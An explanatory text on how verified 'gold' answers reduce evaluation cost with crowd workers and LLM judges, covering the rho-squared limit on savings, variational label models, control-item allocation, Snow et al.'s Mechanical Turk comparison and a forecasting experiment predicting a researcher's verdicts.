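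How much crowd answers reduce the number of verified answers needed depends on how common each correct answer is. An evaluator might want to estimate the share of scans with tumours to within five percentage points, using the earlier worker who says "tumour" for 90% of scans with a tumour and 30% of those without. If half of the scans have tumours, ρ² is 0.375, and the worker's answers cut the number of verified scans needed from 385 to 241. If only a tenth have tumours, ρ² is 0.14, and the number falls only from 139 to 119.

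Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can save more than a fraction ρ² of the verified items when each answer is scored as either right or wrong and the verified items are a simple random sample. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge is no more accurate at scoring the model's answers than the model is at answering. Such a judge can therefore save at most half of the verified items, however many labels it provides.

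Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge grades 90% of those answers correctly. At best, the judge rejects all the wrong answers and an equal number of right ones. Then ρ² is 0.44, and the evaluator needs 77 verified items instead of 139 for a five-point margin of error. If half the judge's mistakes are on right answers and half are on wrong ones, ρ² is 0.20 and the evaluator needs 111.

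Savings in practice were often smaller. On MMLU, the judges saved less than half of the verified items except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Even GPT-4 saved less than half when it judged the weaker Llama 3 70B. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' answers, GPT-4 saved nearly half for some models. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its chosen answers increased the savings, but not to more than half for models about as good as the judge.

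The limit is looser if the judge is better at judging than the model is at answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could cut the number of verified items needed by up to three quarters. Such a judge may be realistic for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Dorner and colleagues note that their results also cover human crowds, so a majority vote that is less accurate than the model has the same limit.

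Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using if its ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if its ρ² is below 0.2. By the rule of thumb, a judge reduces the number of verified items needed by 40% when ρ² is 0.4 and by 20% when it is 0.2.

### Verified items in the variational model

Verified items can improve the crowd labels themselves. Liu and colleagues show that their variational model can include these items by fixing their labels and using each worker's record on them to update the prior for that worker's reliability. If the prior is Beta(α, β) and a worker gets a of the verified items right and b wrong, the new prior is Beta(α + a, β + b).

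In the earlier four-item example, where C disagrees with A and B on two items and each worker has a Beta(2, 1) prior, the exact probability that A and B are right on a disputed item is 0.81. Suppose the evaluator verifies one disputed item and finds that C is right. C's prior becomes Beta(3, 1), with a mean of 0.75, while A's and B's become Beta(2, 2), with a mean of 0.5. The probability that A and B are right on the other disputed item falls to 0.38, so its label switches to C's answer. The probability that a unanimous answer is right also falls, from 0.89 to 0.72. Liu and colleagues call this spread of information from verified to unverified items a "wave effect".

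A few verified items can also rule out a flipped solution. If the correct solution labels 80% of items correctly, the flipped one labels 20% correctly. An evaluator who verifies five random items and keeps the solution that matches most of them will choose correctly 94% of the time.

Telling good workers from mediocre ones takes more verified answers. In the example of scans with a misleading shadow, the specialist is right 90% of the time and an ordinary worker 74%. The evaluator would have to verify about 44 randomly chosen scans for the expected gap between them to reach twice its standard error. If the evaluator verifies only scans on which the two disagree, about 11 are enough, because the scans on which they agree don't help determine which worker is better.

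Employers often mix verified items into the work without telling workers which ones they are. Every such control item takes the place of one that still needs an answer. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, calculate the best balance for numerical answers, such as prices, when each worker tends to guess too high or too low by a fixed amount. If each worker answers ℓ items, k of them control items, and the evaluator estimates each worker's bias from those k alone, the expected squared error of the final answers is proportional to

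(1 + 1/k)/(ℓ − k).

The best number of control items (items with verified answers) to give each worker is roughly the square root of the number of items the worker answers. For workers who answer 100 items each, the best number is nine. Compared with using nine, the squared error would be 65% larger with one control item and 21% larger with 30.

Estimating the biases and the answers jointly takes fewer control items, because workers' answers to the other items also help reveal their biases. With 1,000 items to label and 1,000 workers, three control items per worker are enough. Some control items are still necessary, because the workers' answers alone can't show whether everyone guesses too high. The joint method may do badly if its assumptions about workers' errors are wrong.

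### How many non-experts match one expert?

*Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) used verified items to compare Mechanical Turk workers with experts on five language tasks. Ten workers answered each item. In one task, workers rated 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were overall. Six experts had already rated the same headlines.

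The researchers measured how strongly one expert's ratings correlated with the average ratings of the other five experts. They then replaced the single expert's ratings with the average ratings of several workers and looked for the smallest group whose average correlated at least as strongly.

| Rating | One expert | Ten workers | Workers needed to match one expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anger | 0.459 | 0.675 | 2 |
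| Disgust | 0.583 | 0.746 | 2 |
| Fear | 0.711 | 0.689 | more than 10 |
| Joy | 0.596 | 0.632 | 7 |
| Sadness | 0.645 | 0.776 | 2 |
| Surprise | 0.464 | 0.496 | 9 |
| Positive or negative | 0.759 | 0.844 | 5 |
| Average | 0.603 | 0.694 | 4 |

On average, four workers matched one expert, and all 7,000 ratings cost $2. But the number of workers needed varied widely between emotions, so an employer couldn't have known how many to hire without some expert ratings. The match was also measured by correlation, which isn't affected by a constant bias. If every worker had rated every headline 20 points too high, the figures would be the same.

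Snow and colleagues also used expert answers to estimate each worker's confusion matrix, then weighted the votes accordingly. Averaged over groups of two to ten workers, this raised accuracy by 4.0 percentage points on the *rte* task and 3.4 points on the task of deciding which event came first. They estimated the matrices from 95% of the items and tested them on the other 5%, rotating which items they held out, so an evaluator with only a few verified items would probably gain less.

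Verified answers can be wrong too. In a task about the meaning of the word "president", the workers' majority differed from the answer key on only one of 177 items. The error was in the key, which labeled a sentence about the Egyptian president as referring to the head of a company.

### Predicting a researcher's verdicts

Another experiment tested whether forecasters could stand in for an expert who has time to check only some items. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in books, picked ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe. She spent three minutes on each and recorded how likely she thought it was to be true. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research. The more their forecasts improved on the group's combined forecast, the more they earned.

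Van Nostrand evaluated eight of the ten claims, chosen at random. The forecasters didn't know which ones she would evaluate, so they had a reason to work on all of them. In principle, the same eight evaluations could have motivated forecasts on a hundred claims, although the rewards would have had to grow accordingly.

The 19 forecasters, recruited mainly through a mailing list for people interested in forecasting, predicted her conclusions well. Their combined forecast averaged a logarithmic score of −0.5, about the score for giving a 70% probability to an event that happens. Her own three-minute estimates scored about −4, similar to giving such an event 5%. A group of online crowdworkers did about as badly. On most claims, the first two forecasts provided most of the improvement.

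However, the organisers estimated that a combined forecast cost 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly, counting the value of everyone's time. For the same cost, the forecasters provided about 73% as much information as she did.

The comparison between the two groups is weak. The organisers added the crowdworkers after the main experiment, gave them less time and didn't tell them whose conclusions they were predicting. Van Nostrand also read the forecasters' evidence, with their opinions and probabilities removed, before she reached her conclusions, which may have moved her towards their forecasts. Eight claims are also too few to measure accuracy precisely.

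The forecasters were predicting Van Nostrand's verdicts, which might be wrong. To test how reliable they were, she spent three more hours on each of two randomly chosen claims and rated the others again from her notes a week later. Her ratings changed little, but that could also happen if she relied on the same mistaken source both times.
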